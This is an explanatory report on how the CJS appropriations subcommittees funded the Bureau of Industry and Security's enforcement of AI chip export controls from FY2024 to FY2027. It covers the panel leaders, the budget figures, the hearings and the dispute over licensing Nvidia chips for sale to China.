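# The congressional appropriators who fund AI chip export enforcement, 2023–2026

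## Who sets the budget for export enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses sensitive exports and enforces the export rules. It deals mainly with "dual-use" goods, civilian products that also have military uses. In October 2022 it began restricting sales to China of advanced chips for training and running AI, and chip smuggling has since become one of its best-known problems.

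Congress determines how many investigators BIS can assign to export enforcement. The House and Senate appropriations subcommittees on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, known as the CJS subcommittees, write the bureau's yearly budget. Six people led them between 2023 and 2026.

### What BIS does about AI chips

A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to a restricted country or buyer has to apply to BIS for a license. Licensing officers and engineers in the bureau's Export Administration unit study the chip, the customer and the stated use, and approve or refuse the sale. BIS issues about 40,000 licenses a year for all kinds of goods, twice as many as in 2012, according to a letter to Congress from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2024).

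A separate unit, Export Enforcement, pursues people who sell without a license or lie to get one. Its head, David Peters, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that BIS handles both civil and criminal enforcement of the dual-use export laws (Peters, 2026). In a civil case, BIS can itself fine a company. In a criminal case, its agents gather the evidence and the Justice Department prosecutes. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS under President Trump, gave one example in his July 2026 testimony. Agents helped obtain the indictment of three people over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to move servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia. This is known as diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a forbidden user or country, often through a third country.

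Diversion is hard to see from Washington, so BIS also posts enforcement officials, called export control officers, abroad to check where goods have ended up. Kessler (2026) put the number of enforcement officials overseas at 25, in a unit with 299 budgeted positions, some of which may be vacant.

### How the money gets to BIS

The CJS bill funds BIS along with the FBI, the federal prisons, NASA, the National Science Foundation, the weather service and the census. It provided $82.5 billion in regular funding for fiscal year (FY) 2025, which ended on 30 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025). BIS had about $191 million of that, or less than a quarter of one percent.

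The FY2026 line for BIS went through these stages:

1. The president's budget made a request, in this case $303 million, or $112 million more than the year before. The same budget asked Congress to cut the CJS bill as a whole by 17.9 percent, so BIS was a rare winner.
2. Each chamber's full Appropriations Committee splits its total among twelve subcommittees. That split is a ceiling. If a CJS subcommittee wants to give BIS more, it has to give something else less.
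3. The House subcommittee published its bill on 14 July 2025 and approved it the next day by 9 votes to 6. Axios' *House approps panel approves Commerce-Justice-Science bill* (2025) put the BIS line at $303 million, the full request.
4. The full committee can then amend the bill. In the Senate this stage began on 10 July 2025 and promptly stalled, because senators were fighting over where to build the new FBI headquarters. The committee reported the bill a week later.
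5. Each chamber may pass its own version on the floor, but both must in the end approve identical text, so senior appropriators from the House and Senate negotiate one. The FY2026 agreement put CJS in a package with two other spending bills.
6. President Trump signed the package on 23 January 2026, a date that comes from the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). The fiscal year was by then almost four months old.

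BIS came out with an increase of $44 million, a figure from a later letter by ARI (2026).

A subcommittee chair has most influence at the third stage, before anyone votes, because the chair's draft sets a number for every agency. Anyone who wants a different number then has to argue for it, with little time to do so. In 2023, 2025 and 2026, the House committee published its CJS bill one day before the subcommittee met, and the 2026 meeting began at eight in the morning. A member who wanted more for BIS had less than a day to find an account to take it from. People in Washington call the subcommittee chairs "cardinals", a nickname that SpacePolicyOnline's *Hal Rogers, Ken Calvert to Chair Key House Appropriations Space Subcommittees* traces to their power over annual funding.

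The chair's power has limits, though. The full House committee sets the ceiling. It approved the FY2024 split by 33 votes to 27 in June 2023, and for FY2027 it left CJS with $77.341 billion, which the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* (2026) counts as $670 million less than the year before. The chair's draft can also change before it becomes law. In FY2026, the House subcommittee gave BIS everything the president had asked for, but the final law provided roughly two-fifths of the requested increase. The chair can shape the number again in the House–Senate negotiation, but the other chamber has an equal say there.

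In some years Congress doesn't agree on a CJS bill and instead passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually keeps agencies at the previous year's rate. It did this for the whole of FY2025, and most CJS accounts stayed at FY2024 levels. The president can also block money that Congress designates as emergency spending, which doesn't count toward the agreed spending limits, because agencies can't spend it unless the White House approves the designation too. In March 2025 the White House approved only $1.441 billion of the $2 billion that Congress had designated this way in the CJS accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service.

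The FY2027 bill was still unfinished in early December 2026, although the full House committee had approved its version on 13 May by 32 votes to 28. Funding for most agencies was due to run out on 11 December. In *Science Policy Faces a Post-Election Shake-Up in Congress*, Vergano (2026) expected the outgoing Congress to make the final decisions.

### The six leaders

The majority party in each chamber supplies the chair. The senior member of the minority party on the panel is the ranking member.

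| Panel | 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025) | 119th Congress (January 2025 to January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| House chair | Hal Rogers (Republican, Kentucky), approved 16 January 2023 | Hal Rogers |
| House ranking member | Matt Cartwright (Democrat, Pennsylvania) | Grace Meng (Democrat, New York), announced 15 January 2025 |
| Senate chair | Jeanne Shaheen (Democrat, New Hampshire), announced for this Congress 15 February 2023 | Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas), listed in the record 29 January 2025 |
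| Senate ranking member | Jerry Moran, announced 15 February 2023 | Chris Van Hollen (Democrat, Maryland), listed in the record 29 January 2025 |

The Senate dates come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Murray, Collins Announce Appropriations Subcommittees Leadership and Rosters for 118th Congress* (2023) and the Congressional Record's *Subcommittee Memberships of the Senate Committee on Appropriations for the 119th Congress* (2025).

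Rogers is the longest-serving member of the House and once chaired the full Appropriations Committee. House Republicans on the committee choose their subcommittees in order of seniority, subject to a six-year limit, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *Committees, Most Subcommittees Set for 118th Congress* explains. Rogers moved to the CJS post from the panel that funds the State Department, and did not get it through any background in export controls. At the start of 2025, he named weather alerts, NASA and "rooting out waste" as his priorities. In April 2026, he said that the Commerce request sought to "counter the strong-arm trade tactics of China" (Rogers (2026), in *Rogers Remarks at Budget Hearing on Department of Commerce*).

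Cartwright had chaired the same subcommittee in 2021 and 2022, when Democrats held the House, and he lost his seat in the 2024 election. Groups that wanted a bigger BIS budget lobbied him and Rogers together. In May 2024, for example, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sent the subcommittee written testimony asking it to fund the bureau's full budget request (Hammond (2024), in *Supporting the Bureau of Industry and Security*).

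Meng replaced him. Her record on technology is mostly about science funding. According to Zhang (2025), in *Congress Selects New Top Appropriators for Science Agencies*, she had pressed for more money for the National Science Foundation and NASA's education office, and on taking the post she stressed public safety, education, jobs and family costs.

Shaheen first became chair before 2023, after four years as the panel's vice chair. The achievements she listed then were domestic: anti-opioid money, police grants, help for New Hampshire's fisheries, and programs on violence against women (Office of Sen. Jeanne Shaheen, *Shaheen Named Chair of Pivotal Commerce, Justice, Science Appropriations Subcommittee*). In January 2025 she moved to the agriculture subcommittee as ranking member.

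Moran went from ranking member to chair when Republicans won the Senate. His announced goals concerned space, above all returning American astronauts to the Moon, and science education. In July 2025 he confirmed to a trade publication that the Senate bill raised BIS's budget but could not recall by how much.

Van Hollen could not recall the figure either. "It's a healthy amount, believe me," he said, in Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase*. In his earlier statement on becoming ranking member, he talked about Maryland-based agencies and science and technology. The Office of Sen. Chris Van Hollen's *Van Hollen Announced Ranking Member of Influential Commerce, Justice, Science Appropriations Subcommittee* lists more than thirty departments, agencies and programs under the panel, but not BIS.

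Export enforcement was a minor part of how these members described the job when they took it on. This probably reflects the size of the CJS bill more than hostility to BIS, since both Senate leaders readily claimed credit for the increase.

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will take over the committee chairs in January 2027. K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains that the parties formally settle committee posts when the new Congress meets. By early December, no announcement had appeared of who will next lead the Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) subcommittees.

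### Appropriators, authorizers and who testifies to whom

An authorizing committee writes an agency's powers and oversees how it uses them, but does not set its yearly funding. For BIS, the authorizers are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. In April 2026, House Foreign Affairs approved a set of export control bills, including one by Michael McCaul that would make BIS start from a "presumption of denial" for sensitive technology exports (Office of Rep. Michael McCaul, *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup*, 2026). The bills would not fund more staff. That same week, on 23 April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick asked the House CJS appropriations subcommittee for more enforcement staff, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

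In practice, the roles of overseeing BIS and funding it overlap. Van Hollen sits on Senate Banking as well as on appropriations, so he helps do both. Appropriators can also steer an agency through report language, the instructions that accompany a spending bill. In July 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich used an amendment to the CJS bill to ask Commerce for a plan to reward people who report illegal chip exports. Rounds had introduced a similar proposal as a separate bill that April.

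The best-known hearings on the BIS budget can be confusing because they took place before a committee that does not write that budget.

| Date | Witness | Panel | Does the panel set BIS funding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2022 | Alan Estevez, head of BIS | Senate Banking | No |
| 28 February 2023 | Estevez | House Foreign Affairs | No |
| 18 April 2023 | Gina Raimondo, Commerce Secretary | House CJS | Yes |
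| 21 March 2024 | Estevez | House Foreign Affairs | No |
| 4 June 2025 | Lutnick | Senate CJS | Yes |
| 5 June 2025 | Lutnick | House CJS | Yes |
| 12 June 2025 | Kessler, head of BIS | House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | No |
| 23 April 2026 | Lutnick | House CJS | Yes |
| 14 July 2026 | Kessler | House Foreign Affairs | No |

Estevez, who ran BIS under President Biden, addressed his 2022 statement to the Senate Banking Committee (Estevez, 2022). The Washington Times (2023) covered his February 2023 appearance. Kessler's June 2025 hearing had the BIS budget in its title, but Bill Huizenga, who leads the House Foreign Affairs Committee's South and Central Asia Subcommittee, chaired it (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing*, 2025).

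Neither Estevez nor Kessler appears as a witness in any known record of a CJS hearing from 2023 to 2026. They may still have testified, because the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* page leaves many of the subcommittee's meetings untitled. In the known records, Commerce sent its secretary to the appropriators, while the bureau's own officials testified to other committees. Hill Heat's *House Appropriations Committee* (2025) lists Lutnick as the only witness on 5 June 2025. Peters's predecessor Matthew Axelrod and the licensing chief Thea Kendler testified to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee in December 2023 (Axelrod (2023) and Kendler (2023)), and Axelrod's deputy Kevin Kurland testified to a Senate Homeland Security panel the following month (Kurland (2024)).

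This affects what appropriators hear about export enforcement. A Commerce secretary answers for the whole department, and at the June 2025 House hearing members asked several questions about the census, according to The Census Project's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Testifies on Fiscal Year 2026 Funding Request* (2025). Kessler could talk about caseloads and overseas posts for a full hearing, but to a committee that could not fund them. Appropriators do get the details in writing, in budget documents that cover every post and program. In 2026 those documents reached the House subcommittee the same week as Lutnick's hearing, and Rogers complained about the timing in his opening remarks.

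## What BIS asked for and what Congress gave

Congress gave BIS $191 million a year in FY2023, FY2024 and FY2025, the first three fiscal years of the AI chip rules. It raised BIS's funding to $235 million in FY2026. For FY2027, both chambers have drafted bills that would increase that amount by at least 75%, but neither bill has become law.

| Fiscal year | Request | House bill | Senate bill | Enacted | Positions |
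|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | — | — | — | $191 million | 585 funded |
| 2025 | $223.4 million | — | — | $191 million, of which BIS could spend $171 million | 611 requested |
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million | 830 requested |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414.2 million (draft, no vote yet) | None by early December 2026 | 1,077 requested |

A dash means that no figure is available.

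### FY2024 and FY2025: no increase

GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between FY2013 and FY2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. About 60 percent of the new money came in FY2022 and FY2023. Funding then went flat, just as the bureau was taking on the October 2022 chip rules.

For FY2025 the Biden administration asked for $32.4 million more and 26 new positions. Very little of this was for investigators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2025 President's Budget Request* (2024) assigned seven of the 26 positions to Export Enforcement. Six of those seven, along with $8 million, were to keep export control officers in Finland and Taiwan and add more in Central and South America. Ten positions and $8.9 million were for work under President Biden's executive order on safe and trustworthy AI, which is separate from catching chip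 smugglers.

Hammond, in the May 2024 testimony supporting the request, put the increase at $43.11 million, but the bureau's own tables give the lower figure.

The full-year continuing resolution, which President Trump signed on 15 March 2025, kept BIS at $191 million instead. In practice that was a small cut, because the bureau had estimated that pay raises, higher rent and other increases would add $18.2 million to the cost of its existing programs.

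### The $20 million that BIS could not spend

Some sources put the FY2025 budget at $171 million instead of $191 million. The difference is $20 million that carried an emergency designation.

The label dated from the FY2024 law. President Biden approved it that year, so the agencies got their money. The FY2025 stopgap carried over the labels, along with a condition that, according to the Congressional Research Service, made each amount available only if the president "subsequently so designates all such amounts".

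On 24 March 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sent Congress a partial approval that left out $559 million in CJS accounts, including the $20 million for BIS.

Congress provided $191 million, but BIS could spend only $171 million. The Congressional Research Service uses the $191 million figure because its tables include emergency money whether or not the White House agreed to release it. The baseline affects how large later increases look. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* described the $303 million House bill as an increase of 59 percent over what Congress had enacted, or 77 percent over what BIS could spend.

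The protests came quickly, and from both parties. The Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported on three letters from lawmakers to OMB's director, Russ Vought:

- Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, and Patty Murray, its senior Democrat, challenged OMB's authority to pick and choose. They also complained that they had learned of the decision from the press. Their objection was to the partial approval of emergency money in general.
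- Chris Van Hollen joined Elizabeth Warren and four other Democrats in a letter about BIS specifically. They called the decision "illegal and reckless", noted that it removed 10.5 percent of the bureau's budget, and asked for its legal basis and its expected effect on enforcement.
- Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on House Appropriations, argued that the president had to take all of the emergency money or none of it. She pointed out that Vought had followed this reading when he ran OMB in Trump's first term.

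The word "all" in the law supports DeLauro's reading. Under that reading, the president could still lawfully have denied BIS its $20 million, but only by refusing the whole sum, including the emergency money the White House wanted to keep.

The letters had not restored the money by mid-July 2025, when Export Compliance Daily still counted it as cut. No later reversal is known, and the fiscal year ended on 30 September.

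### FY2026: two-fifths of the requested increase

The Trump administration had meanwhile asked for $112 million more than the bureau's $191 million baseline, and 245 more positions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request*. This time nearly all of the increase was for enforcement. Export Enforcement would have received $106 million and 226 positions, taking it from 247 positions to 473. The other $6 million would have paid for 19 specialized engineers and related staff in the licensing unit. Kessler told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that the money would go toward nearly 200 enforcement agents, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

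The House bill provided the full $303 million. The Senate committee approved its own version by 19 votes to 10 on 17 July 2025. Van Hollen had promised a "healthy amount" a week earlier, and the bill added $20 million. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* gave the total as $211 million, an increase of 10.5 percent.

The two chambers were $92 million apart. Their negotiators released a compromise on 5 January 2026 that gave BIS $235 million, much closer to the Senate's number than to the House's. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, the package passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15, and the White House issued a statement supporting it.

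The $44 million increase was 39 percent of the increase BIS had asked for. Compared with the $171 million BIS could actually spend the year before, the increase was $64 million.

The president had asked Congress to cut the rest of the Commerce Department, but Congress refused and gave the department $2.5 billion more than he requested. Commerce accounts generally got more than the president wanted, and the Congressional Research Service lists only two exceptions, BIS and the account that pays for the periodic censuses. Appropriators were restoring money to programs that the White House had tried to shrink or close, and they had to stay under a spending ceiling.

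The increase also added fewer positions than its size suggests. Export Enforcement had 247 positions in the FY2024 budget and 299 by the time of Kessler's July 2026 testimony, an increase of 52, less than a quarter of the 226 requested. Part of the new money probably covered two years of rising costs, for which the FY2026 request had included no separate adjustment. Some of the 299 positions may also be vacant.

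### FY2027: a larger request, and chambers closer together

In April 2026 the administration asked for $450 million for BIS, $215 million more than the bureau had just received. The Office of Management and Budget's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* called this the largest investment in the bureau's history. The administration had described its FY2026 request in much the same way, and both descriptions were accurate.

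The request would pay for 1,077 positions, against 585 in FY2024. The main additions are:

- 290 enforcement agents and 23 support specialists, at a cost of nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call.
- 57 posts to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers who would assess license applications and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases. These figures come from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, a note by a trade law firm.

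The new agents, support specialists and posts for leads and prosecutions total 370, which would take Export Enforcement from 299 positions to 669. The number of its officials abroad would rise from 25 to 65. In its last request, the Biden administration asked for seven new posts in the same unit.

The trade lawyer Olga Torres (2026) calculated that about $255 million of the $450 million is for export enforcement. This is roughly three times what the unit had in FY2024. Some of the remainder has little to do with chips. According to OMB's budget, the increase would also strengthen BIS's "Section 232" investigations, which examine whether imports threaten national security and can lead to tariffs.

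As in the previous year, BIS was growing while the president proposed cutting the Commerce Department as a whole, this time by 12.4 percent (James 2026, *Overview of FY2027 CJS Appropriations*).

The House subcommittee approved its bill on 30 April 2026, a week after Lutnick's hearing, according to *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)* in the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy. The bill again gave BIS its full request. To do this under a lower ceiling, the House Appropriations Committee cut other parts of Commerce. The standards institute NIST would lose 29.6 percent of its funding, the International Trade Administration 25.3 percent and the Minority Business Development Agency 73 percent.

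The full committee's 32–28 vote on 13 May followed party lines. Bloomberg Government's *Commerce-Justice-Science Bill Gets Committee Nod* (2026) reported that the fight was over cuts to science and economic development agencies, so the result should not be read as a vote on export enforcement.

The Senate took much longer. Its appropriations committee posted a text on 12 November, nine days after the midterm elections, without voting on it. *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) is marked as a draft for the committee's use in preparing for a vote. It would give BIS $414,189,000, including about 83 percent of the requested increase, compared with 39 percent in FY2026.

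The gap between the House and Senate proposals for BIS has narrowed from $92 million to about $36 million. The Senate would still give BIS less than the House would, even though its CJS bill is larger overall, at $81.1 billion against $77.3 billion.

The Senate draft sets no deadline for BIS to spend $94 million of its budget, which could matter for hiring. If BIS receives its budget late in the year and has to recruit and train hundreds of agents with it, it would not have to rush to spend that part by 30 September 2027.

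### The stopgap, and what comes after 11 December

None of this money is available yet. Roll Call's *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat* (2026) reports that the House cleared a stopgap on 1 September 2026 to keep agencies open through 11 December. Stopgaps sometimes contain exceptions, known as anomalies, that let an agency spend at a higher rate. None is known for BIS, so the bureau has presumably been spending at its FY2026 rate of $235 million a year.

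At that rate, BIS gets about $15 million less each month than it would under the Senate draft. A later full-year law could make up the difference, but BIS would have less of the year left to hire people.

The most likely next step is another stopgap. Mike Rounds, who sits on Senate Appropriations, told reporters in November that nobody was talking about finishing the regular bills, only about an extension "until sometime in February or March". *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that the administration had suggested an end date of 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. It also reported that the White House had sent Congress a list of additions it wanted in the stopgap, including defense funding, the Golden Dome missile defense project, wildfire suppression and unspecified "other priorities".

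By 7 December the two chambers had not agreed even on the form of the extension. Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*, described a large Senate package that would fund the government into early 2027 and include the annual defense policy bill, a farm bill and possibly health care measures. House Republican leaders reportedly wanted a separate funding bill. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, demanded one at current spending levels. The talks also depended on a compromise over money for the war with Iran. Funding could still lapse after 11 December.

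An extension into February or March would let the new Democratic majorities set BIS's final funding, which Vergano had expected the outgoing Congress to do. An extension to 31 March would also use up half of the fiscal year that the $450 million was meant to cover.

### What the committees told BIS to do about AI chips

On AI chips, the committees have attached few instructions to the money.

In 2024 testimony, Hammond asked the House subcommittee for report language requiring Commerce to report on its ability to detect chip smuggling, on Chinese access to controlled chips through cloud services, and on whether mechanisms built into the chips could help control who uses them. But the FY2025 bill never became law, and a stopgap ordinarily comes without new report language.

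The most specific instruction known from this period is the July 2025 whistleblower amendment by Rounds and Heinrich, which calls illegal exports of advanced chips to foreign adversaries a "growing national security threat". Export Compliance Daily described what Commerce's plan for a rewards program should cover:

- who would be eligible for a reward, and how BIS would decide the amount
- how BIS would coordinate with other agencies
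- "strict protections" for the identity and safety of whistleblowers
- how much money the program would need for administration and oversight.

The amendment also "encouraged" BIS to set up secure reporting channels and put resources into following up credible tips. It did not create a program or set aside money for one. Report language like this lacks the force of statute, but agencies usually take it seriously because the same committee will write their next budget.

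The Senate's FY2027 draft allows BIS to pay "awards of compensation to informers" under the export control law. This provision only permits the spending, and similar wording was in BIS's funding line well before 2025, so it is not the program that Rounds and Heinrich proposed.

Congress has been firmer about other exports. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026* highlights a binding ban on using the money to require certain export licenses for firearms, which BIS also regulates. In describing the BIS funding, it mentions only "the illicit export of dual-use technologies".

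The FY2027 documents are similarly broad. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens by grouping BIS with the trade agencies that receive "targeted investments" to spur economic growth. In its summary, the House committee says its increase for BIS will support President Trump's export control strategy. It also lists an order on promoting exports of American AI technology among the executive orders the bill supports.

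## The arguments over how much to spend

Almost nobody in this debate wants BIS to shrink. People disagree about how fast it should grow and what Congress should cut to pay for that growth. Some also doubt that more investigators will achieve much while the government licenses powerful chips for sale to China. Nvidia, which makes the chips at the center of the dispute, has argued that the controls themselves don't work.

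### The case for the full request

The case for more funding starts with BIS's workload. In March 2024 Alan Estevez told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that exports requiring a BIS license had grown by about 126 percent since 2014, while total US exports had grown by about 62 percent since 2010. He added that BIS's funding had been flat since 2010 after adjusting for inflation. ARI repeated these figures to Rogers and Cartwright that June. It also cited Gina Raimondo, then Commerce secretary, who had said in December 2023 that her department needed more money to halt China's chip drive.

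The licensing figures are more convincing than the claim that BIS's budget was flat. BIS's funding roughly doubled between FY2013 and FY2024, while consumer prices rose by only about a third. "Flat" is more accurate for the years before FY2022.

In 2024 Samuel Hammond told the House subcommittee that BIS had until recently employed a single in-house Mandarin speaker, and now had two. Its agents, he wrote, worked with what amounted to "Google searches and giant spreadsheets". He also argued that the bureau's workload would grow even without new rules. The controls cover chips above a performance level set in 2022 and 2023, and as chips improve, more of what the industry makes will exceed that level.

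Hammond had asked for full funding the year before too, when BIS wanted $222.4 million for FY2024. In *Funding the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), he pointed out that this was less than one percent of the $50 billion Congress had just given Commerce to support the US chip industry. He also suggested that the 247 enforcement positions in the request might be too few.

The Trump administration has made a similar case with much larger numbers. In June 2025 Kessler told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that the FY2026 request would raise the number of export control officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios. A year later he was blunter. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the full committee that "our enforcement resources are spread too thin" and that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked for $301 million for the enforcement unit,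 up from $122 million. (Torres's estimate of the enforcement share was lower.)

Kessler also said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The FY2027 request would slightly more than double its positions, so even the full $450 million would leave it far smaller than he said it should be.

Lutnick told House CJS appropriators in April 2026 that fines would bring back the money spent on enforcement. He called BIS "the frontline and our key defense from China" and said that its agents fine companies and "make way, way more revenue for the United States of America", Roll Call reported. That would be a strong argument if the fines continue, but he was describing revenue for the country, not for the bureau, and the subcommittee would still have to fit the nearly $152 million cost of the new agents and support staff under its spending ceiling.

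Rogers argued for the FY2027 bill in broader terms, saying it "maintains a competitive edge over China and protects our technology" (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). In a letter three weeks earlier, ARI had urged Congress to support the full FY2027 request, arguing that every dollar spent on enforcement helps protect the far larger sums that American companies and taxpayers are putting into AI and chips. ARI added that smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of AI chips into China, often through shell companies in countries with little capacity to enforce the rules.

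The members who heard Kessler in July 2026 mostly complained about how he was using the powers he already had:

- Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, said that Commerce had added no Chinese companies to its export control list since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. Kessler answered that it was important to enforce the existing list.
- Bill Huizenga, a Republican, attacked guidance from May 2026 on Blackwell chips, Nvidia's more advanced line. He asked why it said Chinese companies could keep chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler said that companies without a license should report themselves. "That is just a frickin' circle that you talk in," Huizenga replied, in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).
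- Young Kim, also a Republican, asked about Chinese companies that might get US-designed chips through overseas subsidiaries of chip factories. According to Representative Young Kim's office (2026), she also asked how far Japan and the Netherlands had matched US controls on chipmaking equipment.

Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat at the June 2025 hearing, gave the main reply on funding. She supported a bigger BIS budget but objected to the cuts that came with it.

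### Growing BIS without cutting its neighbors

Kamlager-Dove told Kessler, "We can't just slow China down." She noted that the president's FY2026 request would cut the National Science Foundation's budget for chip research by 54 percent and its budget for bringing new chip developments to market by 28 percent. The same CJS bill funds both the foundation and BIS. Paying for export agents by cutting chip research could make it harder to stay ahead of China in AI.

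The Senate's CJS leaders have usually talked about the bill as a whole or, like Shaheen on becoming chair, about its domestic programs. At Lutnick's hearing in June 2025, Moran brought up weather forecasting offices and broadband, and promised to work toward "the right level of federal resources" for Commerce, according to Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*. Van Hollen said he hoped the hearing would be a "restart" of the subcommittee's relationship with the department.

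The Senate committee approved $211 million for BIS that July. In a committee statement, Moran thanked colleagues for supporting law enforcement, NASA's Artemis Moon program, research and competitiveness. He later defended the final FY2026 bill as fiscally responsible, and his office noted that it spent nearly $500 million less than the year before.

For FY2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee wrote that it had sought "a careful balance between the competing priorities" of law enforcement, national security, economic development, science and space, with "limited resources". It also said the 2030 census needed substantial extra money because the Constitution requires a census. These remarks concern the whole bill and don't specifically explain the BIS figure.

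The figures below for the House's FY2027 version come from a summary by the House Appropriations Committee Democrats, and those for the Senate version come from the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

| Agency | House bill | House change from FY2026 | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | $450 million | up $215 million | $414.2 million |
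| International Trade Administration | $440 million | down $142 million | $590 million |
| Census Bureau | $1.5 billion | none | $1.9 billion |
| National Science Foundation | $7 billion | down $1.8 billion | $8.8 billion |
| NASA | $24.4 billion | none | $24.9 billion |

The House bill funds BIS in full and cuts the Commerce Department's overall budget by $981 million. That cut is net of the bureau's increase, so the rest of the department would lose nearly $1.2 billion. Democrats on the committee voted against the bill. In their summary, they attack the cuts to economic development, export promotion and science but describe the BIS increase without criticism.

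The $215 million increase for BIS is too small to account for the cuts to other agencies. It equals less than a fifth of what the rest of Commerce would lose, and canceling it would restore only about an eighth of the cut to the National Science Foundation. The same bill raises the Justice Department's funding by $1.5 billion, about seven times as much.

House Republicans reply that new spending has to be offset. They said they had rejected Democratic amendments that would have "expanded taxpayer spending without offsets". The Senate draft can give BIS most of its increase and still spare the science foundation partly because the draft's total is about $3.7 billion higher than the House's. Under the House ceiling, members who want both would have to name another cut. Hammond suggested taking the money from Commerce activities "less critical to national security", but didn't say which.

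### Policing chips that the government also licenses

A third group of critics questions the purpose of enforcement agents if the government approves the sales. The dispute concerns two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200. Nvidia designed the less powerful H20 to comply with the export rules. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. In December 2025, President Trump also allowed sales of the H200, which is much more capable than the H20 but less advanced than the Blackwell line.

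Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the Senate and House tax committees, described the H200 arrangement in a letter on the website of the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Nvidia's chips, made in Taiwan, first had to come to the United States for a security review. The government collected a 25 percent tariff when they arrived, and Commerce then licensed their export to China. Wyden and Neal called this an apparent "unconstitutional export tax system".

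Other lawmakers thought the president's decision conflicted with enforcement. A group of senators wrote to Lutnick that Trump had announced it just hours after the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips into China. They accused Trump of giving away critical national security controls (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). House members sent their own objection in January, arguing that China could not make the advanced chips its AI industry needs, partly because of the controls (Office of Representative Amo, 2026).

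The June 2025 appropriations hearings took place while the H20 ban was still in force. The administration had approved H200 sales by the Senate CJS hearing on 22 April 2026, where three subcommittee Democrats questioned Lutnick about its China policy. The Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026) reported the exchanges.

- Jeanne Shaheen said she had intelligence that the United States was exporting top-quality chips to China. Lutnick replied, "They have not bought any as of today."
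- Chris Coons asked whether H200s might reach the Chinese military. Lutnick said that Chinese cloud companies wanted the chips but that Beijing had not let them buy any, because it wanted them to invest in domestic ones. Coons concluded that the United States was still offering "incredibly powerful chips that they don't otherwise have access to".
- Chris Van Hollen raised the affiliates rule, which extends export restrictions to companies that a listed firm owns. The administration had suspended it for a year in a trade truce with China. Lutnick called it a smart thing to consider, but "part of the balance of that full trade agreement".

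Lutnick's main defense was that "We are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance." Two weeks later, Senator Coons wrote to him that this testimony seemed to contradict Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said in March that both governments had given the necessary approvals. Coons asked how many chips Commerce had licensed and how many had shipped, according to his office's *Senator Coons investigates Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s statements on Nvidia H200 chip exports* (2026).

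In November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the export control law to publish AI chip license records, as the committee announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. The approved buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

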